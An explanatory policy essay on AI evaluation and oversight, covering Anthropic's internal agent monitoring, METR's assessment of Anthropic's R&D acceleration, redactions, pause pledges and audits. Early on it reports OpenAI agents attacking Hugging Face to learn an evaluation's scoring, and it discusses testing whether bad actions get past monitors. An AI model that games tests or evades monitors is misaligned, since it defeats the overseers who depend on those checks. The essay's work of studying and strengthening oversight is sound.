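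A model that recognises it is being tested doesn't always behave well. METR concluded that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked, so the test gave them a reason to misbehave. Whether a test makes a model behave better or worse, the results can be a poor guide to how it will behave at work.

Tests built from real work, like OpenAI's replays, should be harder for models to recognise as tests. Developers can also monitor the real work. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any time in August, and that an automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions Anthropic analysed, or over 21,000 in a month.

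After the event, a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts each week, and about 50 of those reach a person. If only one flagged transcript in 1,000 contained a serious problem, there would be 100 such transcripts a week, and people would see at most half of them. These figures cover only what the monitors caught. How much they missed matters more, and estimating that requires someone to try to get bad actions past them. METR's *Featured Research* lists one such exercise, from March 2026, on Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents.

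### A pledge that depends on competitors

A developer can test its models honestly and still change what it does when one fails a test. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company wants for increasingly dangerous models, used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards weren't adequate. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

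Anthropic argues again in *When AI builds itself* that a pause by one company would achieve little. It would change who is in front without slowing the others, and if the least cautious developers caught up, everyone could be less safe. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but admits that this would be hard to verify because a company can hide a training run far more easily than a country can hide a missile silo.

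The argument is reasonable for a single company, but if every company adopts it, they become less likely to pause as the race gets closer. Suppose three developers have equally good models and each will pause only when it has a significant lead. None of them has a lead, so none will pause, even if all three models have failed their safety tests.

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some work on their own that summer after the incidents, so competition doesn't prevent every unilateral pause. Those pauses lasted weeks and covered only part of the work, which makes them weak evidence about whether a developer would pause for a year. Anthropic also changed its pledge openly, which is better than quietly counting a failed test as a pass. A developer that won't promise to stop can still promise to say publicly that a model has failed and that it is continuing work on the model anyway.

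### What METR saw at Anthropic

The most thorough outside check so far appeared on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

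METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own progress. It estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at as much as 12 times in informal polls, which METR treated as very weak evidence. A person can finish her own tasks much faster while the company as a whole waits for something else, such as computing power or code review.

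Anthropic's published estimate of the acceleration was 1.7 times. METR's comparable figure was 1.9 times, mainly because METR could include newer, unreleased models.

METR also compared Anthropic's August risk report with a private version. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but hadn't yet doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below twofold and called a higher figure plausible, though Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as concluding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was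 occurring".

The estimate of 1.97 is too uncertain to show whether the true figure is above or below two. A developer needs to decide in advance what to do if the range around an estimate includes a danger threshold, just as the retailer had to decide before its test what to do if the range around the AI's error rate included 3%. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading the later assessment. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes her view that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seems to have been crossed.

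Anthropic's evidence for being under the threshold had also been weakening. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. By August, according to the investment platform Webull, Anthropic had lowered its confidence because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. A test that every new model passes can't measure how far the latest one is above the pass mark.

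### Who decides what an evaluator may publish

METR had the expertise for effective challenge and a good deal of independence, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions on trust. Globaia reports that, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities.

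Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, and so increase the risk METR was studying. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stands against its policy.

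He has a fair reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but not from everyone. Bank examiners see confidential records that the public does not. A government body with similar access could read the unredacted assessment and tell the public whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions. METR did at least keep the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. Without that right, readers might have assumed they were seeing everything.

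Outside review has had some effect on what Anthropic writes. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* accounts for changes METR expected Anthropic to make to its February report. There is less evidence that METR has changed a decision about a model.

Anthropic next plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, separately from METR's assessment. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that these evaluators will get access to systems and data comparable to employees' access. OpenAI has pledged to do the same. Because they are there every day, embedded evaluators could ask whether a test environment is isolated before the test begins, instead of investigating afterwards. But they could also grow close to the colleagues they are supposed to criticise, and they will depend on the company for their access.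 The most important terms are whether evaluators can publish a finding the company dislikes, and whom they can tell if they can't publish it.

### Audits that a developer can't decline

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), its provisions include internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The board committee could help by giving the auditor someone senior to report to who doesn't run the model teams. But the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it, so a company under pressure could drop it, as Anthropic dropped its pause pledge.

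A state audit law such as Illinois's can go further by requiring outside review, so that it no longer depends on an invitation. Whether such a law helps will depend on what auditors are allowed to see and what happens after a bad report. JPMorgan also had a formal review process and still approved a faulty model. An audit that checks only whether a developer followed its own safety policy would also reveal little if the developer had just weakened that policy.

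Companies that pay for audits will usually want to choose the auditor, and a lenient one makes fewer demands on them. California's register of AI auditors could make it easier for outsiders to examine that choice. Being on the register doesn't show that an auditor can find faults, but the state could test this by planting faults for applicants to find.
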